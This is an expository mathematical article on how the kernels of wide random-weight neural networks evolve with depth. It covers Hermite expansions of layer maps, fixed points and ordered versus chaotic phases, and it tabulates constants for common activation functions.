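# How the kernels of deep random-weight networks change with depth: limits, phases and the role of the activation function

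## From random Gaussian layers to a composed kernel

Each layer of a feedforward neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation φ, to every coordinate of the result. Training changes the weights step by step, starting from values that in practice are nearly always independent random numbers, usually Gaussian. The theory of random networks describes the network at this starting point.

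When the layers are very wide, the randomness averages out, and the angle between the representations of two inputs after a layer becomes a fixed function of the angle before it. For a fixed weight scale, that function depends only on the activation function φ. A deep network applies it once per layer, so computing the effect of fifty layers on the geometry of a data set means iterating a function of one real variable fifty times. The random initialization also affects training. Hanin (2021) explains in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that training in some regimes provably stays close to a linear approximation around the initial weights, in which case the statistics of the random network largely determine how training proceeds.

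### Kernels, and the network that produces one

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs such that

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) ≥ 0

for every finite set of inputs x_1, …, x_r and all real numbers c_1, …, c_r. The condition holds exactly when K is an inner product of features, K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, for some map Φ into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Each kernel has its own space of functions, those of the form ⟨v, Φ(x)⟩ for a fixed vector v, and the norm of such a function is the length of the shortest v that produces it. The last hidden layer of a neural network is a feature vector, so a network with frozen hidden weights has a kernel too. If the weights are random, so is the kernel, at least until the width is large.

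The basic case is a fully connected network without biases. Write f_l(x) for the representation of the input x at layer l. Then

f_0(x) = x and f_l(x) = φ(A_l f_{l−1}(x)) for l = 1, …, L,

where layer l has n_l neurons and A_l is a matrix of independent Gaussians with mean 0. The entries of A_1 have variance 1 and those of every later A_l have variance 1/n_{l−1}. The inputs have unit length. The activation is normalised, meaning that E[φ(Z)²] = 1 for a standard Gaussian Z; any φ with a finite, non-zero second moment meets this condition after division by a constant. With these conventions every neuron in a wide network receives an input of variance close to 1, whatever its layer. Under other weight variances, or with random biases, the size of the signal can drift from layer to layer, and one then has to follow it alongside the angle.

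Take two unit-length inputs x and x′ and let ρ = ⟨x, x′⟩ be their correlation, the cosine of the angle between them. Neuron i of the first layer receives X_i = ⟨a_i, x⟩ from the first input and Y_i = ⟨a_i, x′⟩ from the second, where a_i is the i-th row of A_1. Both are weighted sums of the same Gaussians, so the pair is jointly Gaussian, with means 0, variances |x|² = |x′|² = 1 and covariance ⟨x, x′⟩ = ρ. These values fully determine the pair's distribution, so it depends on the inputs only through ρ, not on their dimension or individual directions. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, describe this as rotation invariance. Rotating both inputs together leaves the distribution of the first layer unchanged, so the kernel can only be a function of their dot product. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) also notes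 that, with Gaussian weights, the inputs to the first layer's neurons are exactly Gaussian at every width.

Width enters when one measures how similar the outputs of the layer are. The natural measure is the average (1/n_1) Σ_i φ(X_i)φ(Y_i). Its terms are independent and identically distributed, so by the law of large numbers it converges, as n_1 grows, to

G(ρ) = E[φ(X)φ(Y)],

where X and Y are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. This G is the layer map. For x′ = x the same average converges to E[φ(Z)²] = 1, so both representations have the same length in the limit and G(ρ) is itself the cosine of the angle between them. The second layer repeats the step. Given the first, its neurons receive Gaussian pairs with variances close to 1 and covariance close to G(ρ), and the correlation after two layers is close to G(G(ρ)).

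The difficult part of the proof is justifying the words "close to". All neurons in the second layer take the same random vectors as input, so at finite width they are dependent. Neal's thesis, which started the subject, said they were independent, an error that Hanin points out. Hanin's argument conditions on the previous layer. The inputs to the neurons are then independent of one another, and each is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The covariance is still random, but it is an average, over the previous layer's neurons, of the same function of each neuron's input. The dependence between those neurons is weak enough that a law of large numbers applies to such averages, so one can replace the random covariance with its expectation.

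If a network has a linear output layer and fixed depth and input dimension, its output converges to a Gaussian process as all the hidden widths go to infinity together. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and here its covariance follows the layer-by-layer recursion above. Non-Gaussian weights after the first layer give the same limit if they have mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments. The first layer sums over a fixed number of input coordinates, so the shape of its weight distribution is not averaged out in the limit. How wide a real network must be for the limit to describe it depends on its depth.

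Neal (1996) proved the shallow version of this result in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showing that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights tends to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, noted that this proof established the limit's existence without specifying its covariance, and derived explicit covariance functions for certain activations. In *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), Cho and Saul derived "arc-cosine" kernels from activations including the step function and the ReLU, max(0, x), and composed them up to six levels deep in support vector machines. Composition often lowered the error on their two image-classification tasks, but only when the ReLU kernel was used at every level above the first. They had no formal explanation for this, but guessed that it had to do with the ReLU kernel preserving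 the lengths of its inputs. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017) developed the general theory, for arbitrary activations and wiring, in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, where they call G the dual activation of φ.

### The layer map as a power series

The expectation E[φ(X)φ(Y)] looks like a double integral that one would have to redo for every ρ. Hermite polynomials reduce it to a power series. The normalised Hermite polynomials h_0, h_1, h_2, … come from applying the Gram–Schmidt process to 1, x, x², … under the inner product E[f(Z)g(Z)]. The first four are

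h_0 = 1, h_1 = x, h_2 = (x² − 1)/√2, h_3 = (x³ − 3x)/√6.

The normalised Hermite polynomials h_k form an orthonormal basis of the functions with finite second moment under the Gaussian, so every activation of interest has an expansion φ = Σ a_k h_k with coefficients a_k = E[φ(Z)h_k(Z)]. Because the basis is orthonormal, Σ a_k² = E[φ(Z)²], which is 1 when φ is normalised.

What one needs is the behaviour of these polynomials on a correlated pair. A generating function packs them all together:

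e^{tx − t²/2} = Σ_k (t^k/√k!) h_k(x).

Write this once with s and X and once with t and Y, multiply, and take expectations. The sum sX + tY is Gaussian with variance s² + t² + 2stρ, so E[e^{sX + tY}] = e^{(s² + t²)/2 + stρ}, and the two correction factors cancel everything except the cross term:

E[e^{sX − s²/2} e^{tY − t²/2}] = e^{stρ} = Σ_k (st)^k ρ^k/k!.

The right-hand side contains only equal powers of s and t. On the left, the coefficient of s^j t^k is E[h_j(X)h_k(Y)]/√(j! k!). Comparing the two sides gives

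E[h_j(X)h_k(Y)] = ρ^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

This is one form of Mehler's formula (1866). The more familiar form expands the density of a correlated Gaussian pair, divided by the density of an independent pair, as Σ ρ^k h_k(x)h_k(y). Liang and Tran-Bach (2020) start from that form in *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks*.

Now put the expansion of φ into the definition of the layer map. All the cross terms vanish:

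G(ρ) = Σ_j Σ_k a_j a_k E[h_j(X)h_k(Y)] = Σ_k a_k² ρ^k.

The degree-k part of φ contributes the k-th power of the correlation, with weight a_k². For a normalised φ, these weights form a probability distribution on the non-negative integers, and Liang and Tran-Bach build their branching-process theory on this fact. Most of the properties of G that one needs follow from the series, and Daniely and colleagues collect them in a single lemma.

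- No coefficient is negative, and for a normalised φ they sum to 1. Hence G(1) = 1, and |G(ρ)| ≤ 1 everywhere on [−1, 1].
- On [0, 1] every term is non-decreasing and convex, so G is too. For negative ρ the odd terms change sign and neither property is guaranteed.
- At zero only the constant term survives, and G(0) = a_0² = (E[φ(Z)])². The layer map sends orthogonal inputs to orthogonal representations exactly when φ is centred, meaning E[φ(Z)] = 0.
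- Duality commutes with differentiation. Since h_k′ = √k h_{k−1}, the derivative φ′ has the expansion Σ √k a_k h_{k−1}, and its own layer map is Σ k a_k² ρ^{k−1} = G′(ρ). Setting ρ = 1 gives the slope at one, μ = G′(1) = Σ k a_k² = E[φ′(Z)²].
- Every power series with non-negative coefficients and a finite sum is the layer map of some activation. If the coefficients are b_k, then Σ ±√b_k h_k will do, with any choice of signs.

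The differentiation rule requires φ′ to have a finite second moment. If φ has a jump, the sum Σ k a_k² diverges and the slope at one is infinite.

Because the signs in the last item are free, many activations share the same layer map, as φ(x) and φ(−x) always do. They can still behave differently at finite width. In *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021) designed polynomial activations to produce chosen kernels. They found that reversing the signs of the h_2 and h_3 coefficients did not change the infinite-width kernel but reduced the finite network's random fluctuations around it.

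### Layer maps of common activations

The table gives the layer maps of six activations, each normalised. The last three columns list the squared mean, the weight on the linear part, and the slope at one.

| Activation φ(x) | Layer map G(ρ) | a_0² | a_1² | μ = G′(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, x | ρ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second Hermite, (x² − 1)/√2 | ρ² | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU, √2 max(0, x) | [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ]/π | 1/π | 1/2 | 1 |
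| Step, √2 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise | 1 − arccos(ρ)/π | 1/2 | 1/π | ∞ |
| Exponential, e^{ax − a²} | e^{a²(ρ − 1)} | e^{−a²} | a² e^{−a²} | a² |
| Sine, sin(ax)/√(e^{−a²} sinh a²) | sinh(a²ρ)/sinh(a²) | 0 | a²/sinh(a²) | a² coth(a²) |

The exponential takes three lines. Let φ(x) = Ce^{ax}. Then E[φ(Z)²] = C² E[e^{2aZ}] = C² e^{2a²}, and normalisation requires C = e^{−a²}. (Daniely and colleagues print this constant as e^{−2a²}, a slip that does not affect the layer map they give.) The sum X + Y has variance 2 + 2ρ, so

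G(ρ) = e^{−2a²} E[e^{a(X + Y)}] = e^{−2a²} e^{a²(1 + ρ)} = e^{a²(ρ − 1)}.

For unit vectors |x − x′|² = 2 − 2ρ, so this equals e^{−a²|x − x′|²/2}, the Gaussian or RBF kernel restricted to the sphere. The RBF kernel is probably the most widely used kernel in machine learning. The sine row comes from the same calculation with imaginary exponents, since sin(ax) = (e^{iax} − e^{−iax})/2i. The result is E[sin(aX) sin(aY)] = e^{−a²} sinh(a²ρ), and dividing by the value at ρ = 1 normalises it.

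For the ReLU it is easiest to begin with its derivative, the step function, and let the differentiation rule do the rest. The product of two normalised steps is 2 when X and Y are both positive and 0 otherwise, so the step's layer map is 2 P(X > 0, Y > 0). Represent the pair as X = ⟨g, u⟩ and Y = ⟨g, v⟩, where g is a standard Gaussian vector in the plane and u and v are unit vectors at angle θ = arccos ρ. The direction of g is uniform on the circle. It has a positive inner product with u on one half-circle and with v on another, and the two half-circles overlap in an arc of length π − θ. The probability is therefore (π − θ)/2π, and

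G_step(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

The derivative of √2 max(0, x) is the normalised step, so G_ReLU′(ρ) = G_step(ρ). An antiderivative of arccos ρ is ρ arccos ρ − √(1 − ρ²), and integration gives

G_ReLU(ρ) = ρ − [ρ arccos ρ − √(1 − ρ²)]/π + c.

Normalisation requires G_ReLU(1) = 1, so c = 0. Collecting terms gives the formula in the table. The slope of G_ReLU at one is G_step(1) = 1.

The power series of the ReLU's layer map begins 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π) + …, with no odd powers beyond the first. The terms up to degree 2 carry 97.7 per cent of the total weight and those up to degree 4 carry 99.1 per cent, so for many purposes the ReLU in a wide random layer acts like a low-degree polynomial. One can also truncate the series for other activations, including those whose layer map is hard to derive by hand. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) truncates the Hermite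 expansion at degrees from 1 to 20 and computes the kernel matrix of 1,000 random inputs in 256 dimensions. For all six activations tested, including ReLU and GELU, this approximated the kernel better than Monte Carlo sampling of random neurons did. It worked especially well for the sine and the Gaussian, which are smooth and have Hermite coefficients that decay quickly.

### The composed kernel

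Stacking L layers with the same activation applies the layer map L times. The composed kernel is

K_L(ρ) = G(G(⋯G(ρ)⋯)), with L copies of G.

The composed kernel K_L sometimes has a closed form. The second Hermite polynomial gives K_L(ρ) = ρ^(2^L), and the identity activation gives K_L(ρ) = ρ at every depth. If the layers use different activations, K_L is the composition of their layer maps in order.

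Substituting one power series with non-negative coefficients into another produces a third of the same kind, so K_L is the layer map of some activation. Daniely and colleagues conclude that a single layer with a modified activation can replace two consecutive fully connected layers without changing the kernel. The reverse replacement is not always possible, and Simon and colleagues give ρ² + ρ as an example. If it were a composition of two nonlinear layer maps, each map would contain a term of degree 2 or more, so the composition would contain a term of degree 4 or more, which could not cancel because no coefficient is negative. Depth therefore narrows the set of kernels that fully connected networks can realise, and Simon and colleagues conclude that a wide network needs only one hidden layer.

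That is correct as a statement about which kernels exist, but it relies on designing a new activation for each kernel. The activation that reproduces K_50 for the ReLU differs from the one that reproduces K_2. Someone who has already picked an activation still has to iterate G to find out how more layers change its kernel.

Most real networks are not fully connected, and Daniely and colleagues describe the general case with a computation skeleton. This is a directed graph without cycles whose input nodes stand for parts of the input, each a unit vector, and whose other nodes each carry a normalised activation. Replacing every non-input node by r neurons, and drawing random weights along the edges, turns the skeleton into a network. The skeleton also defines a kernel. At an input node, the kernel is the inner product of the two corresponding parts; at any other node, it is that node's G applied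 to the average of the kernels of the nodes that feed into it. In a fully connected skeleton the first average runs over the whole input, so the kernel depends only on the overall correlation. A convolutional node averages over a small window. For example, suppose the inputs are four signs, ±1 each, the activations are ReLU, and each window covers two neighbouring positions. One copy of an input differs from it only in position 4, and another differs only in position 2. Both copies have overall correlation 1/2 with the original, so a fully connected skeleton gives them the same kernel value. In the convolutional skeleton the three windows have correlations 1, 1, 0 for the first copy and 0, 0, 1 for the second; after G these become 1, 1, 0.318 and 0.318, 0.318, 1, and the next node receives averages of 0.773 and 0.546. Wiring therefore changes which functions have small norm. For inputs of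 n signs, Daniely and colleagues show that in a fully connected skeleton a degree-2 polynomial approximates any function of norm at most n, with an error of order 1/√n. In a convolutional skeleton with exponential activations, every sum of functions of q adjacent coordinates has norm at most a constant times √n times its root-mean-square size, however complicated its local pieces are.

The fully connected ReLU network shows what iteration does in practice. Start with two orthogonal inputs, ρ = 0. The first layer gives

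G(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.318,

and all of it comes from the squared mean a_0², because the other terms vanish at zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two representations always have something in common. For the second layer, √(1 − 0.318²) ≈ 0.948 and arccos(0.318) ≈ 1.247, and so

G(0.318) ≈ [0.948 + (3.142 − 1.247) × 0.318]/3.142 ≈ 0.494.

In the series, the mean again contributes 0.318, the linear term 0.159 and the quadratic term 0.016, while the higher-degree terms together add about 0.0001. The third layer gives G(0.494) ≈ 0.605.

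| Layer | Correlation | Angle between representations |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 90.0° |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71.4° |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60.4° |
| 3 | 0.605 | 52.8° |

Two opposite inputs become orthogonal after one layer, since G(−1) = 0 for the ReLU, and then follow this same path. The correlation keeps rising towards 1 with depth, though each step is smaller than the last. Subtracting the mean from the ReLU and rescaling it to unit second moment moves the correlation towards 0 instead. The layer map becomes (G(ρ) − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π), which keeps orthogonal inputs orthogonal at every depth and reduces a correlation of 0.318 to 0.257 after one layer and 0.204 after two.

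## What the composed kernel converges to, and how the activation decides it

In the ReLU example, the correlation between two orthogonal inputs rose with every layer, and subtracting the activation's mean made correlations fall instead. Both follow from a general result that Daniely and colleagues prove to illustrate what happens in a very deep stack of identical fully connected layers. For every activation other than the identity and its negative, there is a constant ξ between 0 and 1 such that K_L(ρ) tends to ξ for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. An input compared with itself has correlation 1 at every depth, so the limiting kernel separates identical inputs from distinct ones and retains almost nothing else about them. Daniely and colleagues remark that most deep architectures they know of have at most five fully connected layers in a row.

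### Why every starting correlation leads to the same constant

The proof uses the gap D(ρ) = G(ρ) − ρ, the change one layer makes to the correlation ρ. The correlation rises where D is positive, falls where D is negative, and does not change where D is zero.

For correlations between 0 and 1, the gap D satisfies D(0) = a_0² ≥ 0 and D(1) = 0, since G(1) = 1. The layer map is convex on this interval, so D is convex too. If φ has any component of degree 2 or higher, D is strictly convex and so has at most two zeros. One is at ρ = 1, so at most one lies below 1. If φ has no such component, it is a straight line with a non-zero mean, so D(ρ) = a_0²(1 − ρ) and the only zero is at 1. In both cases, the only fixed points in [0, 1] are 1 and the smallest fixed point ξ, which may equal 1.

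D is positive below ξ, because it starts at a_0² and has not yet crossed zero. If ξ is below 1, D is negative between ξ and 1, because a strictly convex function lies below the chord joining its two zeros.

The layer map G is also non-decreasing on [0, 1], which prevents the correlation from overshooting: if ρ ≤ ξ, then G(ρ) ≤ G(ξ) = ξ. A correlation below ξ therefore rises from layer to layer without passing ξ, and one between ξ and 1 falls without passing it. Either way the sequence is monotone and bounded, so it has a limit τ. By continuity,

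G(τ) = lim G(K_L(ρ)) = lim K_{L+1}(ρ) = τ,

so τ is a fixed point. A sequence that falls from a value below 1 cannot have 1 as its limit, which leaves τ = ξ.

Negative correlations need a separate argument, because G may be neither convex nor monotone there. For −1 < ρ < 0 and k ≥ 1, every power satisfies ρ^k ≥ −|ρ|. The coefficients sum to 1, and so

G(ρ) ≥ a_0² − (1 − a_0²)|ρ| ≥ −|ρ| = ρ.

Equality would require a_0 = 0 and no weight on any degree other than 1, which is the excluded linear case. So D is strictly positive on (−1, 0), and a negative correlation always rises. If it reaches zero or above at some layer, the argument for non-negative correlations applies from there. If it stays negative at every layer, it rises to a fixed point in (−1, 0], which can only be 0. Then G(0) = 0 and ξ = 0, so the limit is again ξ.

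Liang and Tran-Bach state the limit for non-negative correlations and extend it to negative ones under an extra condition, such as the absence of fixed points between −1 and 0. The inequality above shows that this condition always holds for a normalised nonlinear activation.

A geometric argument in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (Joudaki and Hofmann, 2024) also shows that the constant cannot be negative. If every pair of distinct inputs approached the same negative correlation c, the matrix of inner products of n representations would approach a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else. The all-ones vector is an eigenvector of that matrix, with eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)c, which is negative once n is large enough (n = 12 suffices for c = −0.1). This is a contradiction, because a matrix of inner products cannot have a negative eigenvalue.

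The endpoint ρ = −1, where the two inputs are exact opposites, depends on the symmetry of φ. Here

G(−1) = Σ (−1)^k a_k²,

the total weight on even degrees minus the total weight on odd degrees. An odd activation such as tanh has weight only on odd degrees, so G(−1) = −1 and opposite inputs stay opposite at every depth. An even activation such as (x² − 1)/√2 has G(−1) = 1: it gives x and −x identical representations after one layer, and they remain identical. If φ is neither odd nor even, G(−1) lies strictly between −1 and 1, and from there the correlation tends to ξ like any other. Daniely and colleagues write that every activation that is not odd has limit ξ at ρ = −1. For even activations this is right only if ξ = 1. With (x² − 1)/√2 the layer map is ρ², so ξ = 0, but the kernel of two opposite inputs equals 1 at every depth.

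### The slope at one separates the phases

Because D is convex and vanishes at ρ = 1, its slope there, D′(1) = μ − 1, determines whether ξ is below 1.

Suppose μ > 1, including the case of an infinite slope. Then D is negative just below 1. It is non-negative at 0, so it crosses zero somewhere in between, and ξ < 1. Now suppose μ ≤ 1. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so

D(ρ) ≥ (μ − 1)(ρ − 1) ≥ 0 on [0, 1].

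For a nonlinear activation, at least one of these inequalities is strict whenever ρ < 1, so the gap has no zero below 1 and ξ = 1.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − ρ), and near ρ = 1 a layer with finite slope μ turns 1 − ρ into approximately μ(1 − ρ). So μ is the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby representations. The network is in the ordered phase when μ < 1 and small differences shrink, in the chaotic phase when μ > 1 and they grow, and critical when μ = 1. Because G has non-negative coefficients, it is convex, so its behaviour near ρ = 1 also helps predict what happens to inputs that start far apart, which is not generally true of dynamical systems.

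Subtracting Σ a_k² = 1 from μ = Σ k a_k² shows which parts of the activation matter:

μ − 1 = Σ_{k≥2} (k − 1) a_k² − a_0².

The linear part of φ has dropped out. The mean of φ pulls all representations together by giving them a common component. The parts of degree 2 and higher push nearby representations apart, more strongly as the degree increases. The phase depends on which effect is larger.

For the ReLU, whose slope is 1, they cancel exactly. The same happens for any activation equal to αx for positive x and βx for negative x, because E[φ(Z)²] and E[φ′(Z)²] both equal (α² + β²)/2, so μ = 1. The leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and the absolute value are therefore also critical. The composed kernel tends to 1 unless α = β.

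The exponential activation e^{ax − a²} can be in any of the three phases, depending on a. Its kernel map has slope a² at correlation 1, so it is ordered for |a| < 1, critical for |a| = 1 and chaotic for |a| > 1. The table shows the correlation through ten layers.

| a² | Initial ρ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.607 | 0.821 | 0.915 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1 |
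| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.531 | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.842 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.819 | 0.696 | 0.544 | 0.302 | 0.204 | 0.203 |

At a² = 2 the constant solves ξ = e^{2(ξ − 1)}, which gives ξ ≈ 0.203. Ten layers take orthogonal inputs and inputs with correlation 0.9 to almost the same value. The constant changes continuously at the transition, and is about 0.824 at a² = 1.1, 0.417 at a² = 1.5 and 0.060 at a² = 3. It never reaches 0, because ξ = G(ξ) ≥ G(0) = a_0², and a_0, the mean of the exponential, is always positive.

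Two bounds give a rough value of ξ in the chaotic phase without solving the equation. Let s = Σ_{k≥2} a_k² be the weight beyond the linear term. Dropping those terms from ξ = G(ξ) leaves ξ ≥ a_0² + a_1²ξ. Replacing every higher power of ξ by ξ² gives ξ ≤ a_0² + a_1²ξ + sξ². Rearranging both, with a_0² + a_1² + s = 1, yields

a_0²/(a_0² + s) ≤ ξ ≤ a_0²/s.

For the exponential at a² = 2, the bounds are 0.186 and 0.228. The size of ξ depends on the ratio of the squared mean to the nonlinear weight, so an almost linear activation with a tiny mean can still have a large ξ.

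### Convergence from any pair of inputs, with and without skip connections

Joudaki and Hofmann turn the limit into a theorem with explicit error bounds. For every nonlinear normalised activation, they show, one fixed point attracts every initial correlation in (−1, 1). That fixed point lies in [0, 1]. Any other fixed point must be 1 or −1, and is unstable. Their theorem has four cases:

- If a_0 = 0, the correlation tends to 0, exponentially fast in the depth.
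- If a_0 ≠ 0 and μ < 1, it tends to 1, exponentially fast.
- If a_0 ≠ 0 and μ = 1, it tends to 1, with an error at most of order 1/L.
- If a_0 ≠ 0 and μ > 1, it tends to a ξ strictly between 0 and 1, exponentially fast.

The limits already follow from the earlier proof by Daniely and colleagues, although Joudaki and Hofmann say that work did not study the global dynamics. They add a bound that holds at every depth and for every starting correlation, with constants obtained from G. Much of the signal-propagation literature instead linearises the layer map around a fixed point. This describes small perturbations of one input well, but Joudaki and Hofmann argue that pictures of a dog and a cat are not small perturbations of each other.

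They also picture the iteration as a continuous-time flow, dρ/dt = G(ρ) − ρ. The right-hand side is the gap D, so the flow raises or lowers ρ at the same values as the network does.

Their theorem extends to networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Joudaki and Hofmann give the residual branch weight r and the activation branch weight √(1 − r²), and pass the residual branch through a random matrix of its own. The two branches are then independent, and the layer map becomes

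G_res(ρ) = (1 − r²) G(ρ) + r² ρ.

Subtracting ρ from both sides gives a gap of (1 − r²)D(ρ), which has the same zeros and signs as D(ρ). A residual connection of fixed strength therefore makes each step smaller without changing the limit or the phase. With r² = 0.9, a layer moves the correlation a tenth as far as a plain layer would from the same starting value. Liang and Tran-Bach obtain the same mixture for centred activations when the skip branch copies the input without a random matrix, and offer it as a reason residual networks tolerate greater depth.

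### Centring always leads to orthogonality

For a centred activation a_0 = 0, and the formula for μ − 1 has only its positive part:

μ − 1 = Σ_{k≥2} (k − 1) a_k².

This is strictly positive unless φ is linear, because Σ k a_k² exceeds Σ a_k² whenever some a_k with k ≥ 2 is nonzero. Since G(0) = a_0² = 0, the smallest fixed point is ξ = 0. Every centred nonlinear activation is therefore chaotic, and as depth grows it makes any two inputs orthogonal in the limit unless they are identical or opposite. In terms of φ, the inequality is E[φ′(Z)²] ≥ Var φ(Z), known as the Gaussian Poincaré inequality.

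Centring changes the layer map of any other non-constant activation as it did the ReLU's, to (G(ρ) − a_0²)/(1 − a_0²), and the slope becomes

μ_c = μ/(1 − a_0²).

Subtracting the mean leaves the derivative of φ unchanged but shrinks the second moment, so the ratio of the two goes up. The formula also implies that a nonlinear activation stays out of the chaotic phase if and only if its squared mean, a_0², is at least 1 − 1/μ_c. The ReLU's squared mean is exactly at this threshold, 1/π. For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−x}), the threshold is about 0.03 and the squared mean is 0.85, so the sigmoid is far inside the ordered phase.

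The sigmoid also shows that a small change to an activation can change its phase. It equals 1/2 + tanh(x/2)/2, which is a scaled tanh plus a constant, and adding the constant changes the limit from 0 to 1. Similarly, sine and cosine differ only by a shift but can be in different phases. The slope for sin(ax) is a² coth(a²), which is above 1 for every non-zero a. The slope for cos(ax) is a² tanh(a²), which is below 1 until |a| reaches about 1.095. At a = 1, the slopes are 1.313 for sine and 0.762 for cosine.

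Layer normalisation can centre the activation φ automatically. It subtracts the average over a layer's neurons from each neuron's value and divides by their standard deviation. Joudaki and Hofmann show that in a wide network its effect on the kernel depends on where it is applied. After the activation, the average over neurons converges to E[φ(Z)], so normalisation centres φ and sends ξ to 0. Before the activation, it has no effect in the limit, because the neurons' inputs already have mean 0 and variance 1. A deep ReLU network with layer normalisation therefore drives distinct inputs together if the normalisation comes before the ReLU and apart if it comes after. Root-mean-square normalisation, which only rescales, leaves the kernel unchanged in either position.

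### Values for common activations

The slope is μ = E[φ′(Z)²]/E[φ(Z)²], so one can compute it without normalising φ first. The table gives the values when every neuron's input has variance 1. Changing the weight or bias variance can change these values, but the ReLU's slope stays at 1 when its input is rescaled. In the table, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the ELU (exponential linear unit) equals x for positive x and e^x − 1 for negative x.

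| Activation | a_0² | μ | ξ | μ after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, x) | 0.318 | 1 | 1 | 1.467 |
| GELU, xΦ(x) | 0.187 | 1.072 | 0.76 | 1.319 |
| Swish, x/(1 + e^{−x}) | 0.120 | 1.067 | 0.66 | 1.212 |
| ELU | 0.040 | 1.036 | 0.60 | 1.079 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−x}) | 0.852 | 0.153 | 1 | 1.034 |
| Normal distribution function, Φ(x) | 0.750 | 0.276 | 1 | 1.103 |
| Step, 1 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise | 0.500 | ∞ | 0.79 | ∞ |
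| tanh(x) | 0 | 1.178 | 0 | 1.178 |
| sin(x) | 0 | 1.313 | 0 | 1.313 |

After centring, ξ is 0 in every row. The ELU illustrates the point about ratios. Its squared mean accounts for only 4 per cent of the weight, but the part beyond the linear term accounts for only 6 per cent, so ξ is 0.60. The step function has an infinite slope, so two nearly identical inputs separate very quickly, but their correlation falls only to 0.79 because half of the step's weight is in its mean.

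GELU and Swish look much like smoothed versions of the ReLU, but they fall on the other side of the boundary. The GELU's slope has a closed form that takes a few lines. Write g for the standard normal density, so that Φ′ = g and g′(x) = −x g(x). The calculation uses Stein's identity, E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)], which is integration by parts against the Gaussian density, and the constant

c = E[g(Z)²] = ∫ g³ dx = 1/(2π√3) ≈ 0.0919.

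For the second moment, apply Stein's identity to f(x) = xΦ(x)²:

E[Z²Φ(Z)²] = E[Φ(Z)²] + 2E[ZΦ(Z)g(Z)].

Φ(Z) is uniform on [0, 1], so E[Φ(Z)²] = 1/3. Applying the identity again to Φg gives E[ZΦ(Z)g(Z)] = c − E[ZΦ(Z)g(Z)], so E[ZΦ(Z)g(Z)] = c/2. The second moment of the GELU is therefore 1/3 + c.

The derivative is φ′(x) = Φ(x) + x g(x), and

E[φ′(Z)²] = E[Φ(Z)²] + 2E[ZΦ(Z)g(Z)] + E[Z²g(Z)²] = 1/3 + c + c/3.

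The last term is c/3 because g³, after division by its integral, is the density of a Gaussian with variance 1/3. Dividing the two results gives

μ = (1/3 + 2/(3π√3)) / (1/3 + 1/(2π√3)) ≈ 0.4559/0.4252 ≈ 1.072.

To find ξ one needs the layer map. The mean of the GELU is E[ZΦ(Z)] = E[g(Z)] = 1/(2√π), and its linear coefficient before normalisation is E[φ′(Z)] = 1/2. The function xΦ(x) − x/2 is even, so no odd degree above 1 appears. After normalisation the layer map is approximately

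G(ρ) = 0.187 + 0.588ρ + 0.211ρ² + 0.012ρ⁴ + 0.002ρ⁶ + …,

and setting it equal to ρ gives ξ ≈ 0.760. In a very deep and very wide GELU network, any two inputs that are neither identical nor opposite end up at an angle of about 40°.

The same constant c gives the slope μ for the normal distribution function. Its derivative is g and its second moment is 1/3, so μ = 3c = √3/(2π) ≈ 0.276. Differentiating the layer map G(ρ) = 3/4 + (3/(2π)) arcsin(ρ/2) at ρ = 1 independently gives the same value. Centring the activation lowers its second moment from 1/3 to 1/12 and raises the slope to 12c ≈ 1.103.

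Most published values agree with these. Joudaki and Hofmann report slopes of 1.07 for GELU, 1.18 for tanh, 1.04 for ELU and 0.15 for the sigmoid, with fixed points of 0.76 for GELU and 0.60 for ELU. Liang and Tran-Bach also find 0.76 for GELU, and give 0.66 for Swish and a slope of about 1.03 for the centred sigmoid. The centred sigmoid's kernel converges to 0 slowly, and in their plots it stays close to the linear kernel even after several compositions, because 98 per cent of its weight is on the linear term.

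The ReLU's slope is an exception. Liang and Tran-Bach print 0.95, but the exact value is 1. They estimated the Hermite coefficients by random sampling and stopped at degree 20. Cutting the exact series at that degree gives 0.943, so truncation explains the shortfall, and sampling error is a likely source of the small difference between 0.943 and 0.95. The terms k a_k² shrink only like k^{−3/2}, so the series has to run past degree 600 to get within 0.01 of the exact value. Joudaki and Hofmann also print 0.95, so they put the ReLU among the activations that converge exponentially and report that only the exponential activation converges at the slower polynomial rate. By their own theorem, the ReLU belongs with the exponential activation at μ = 1. The error affects only the predicted speed of convergence, since the limit is 1 in either case.

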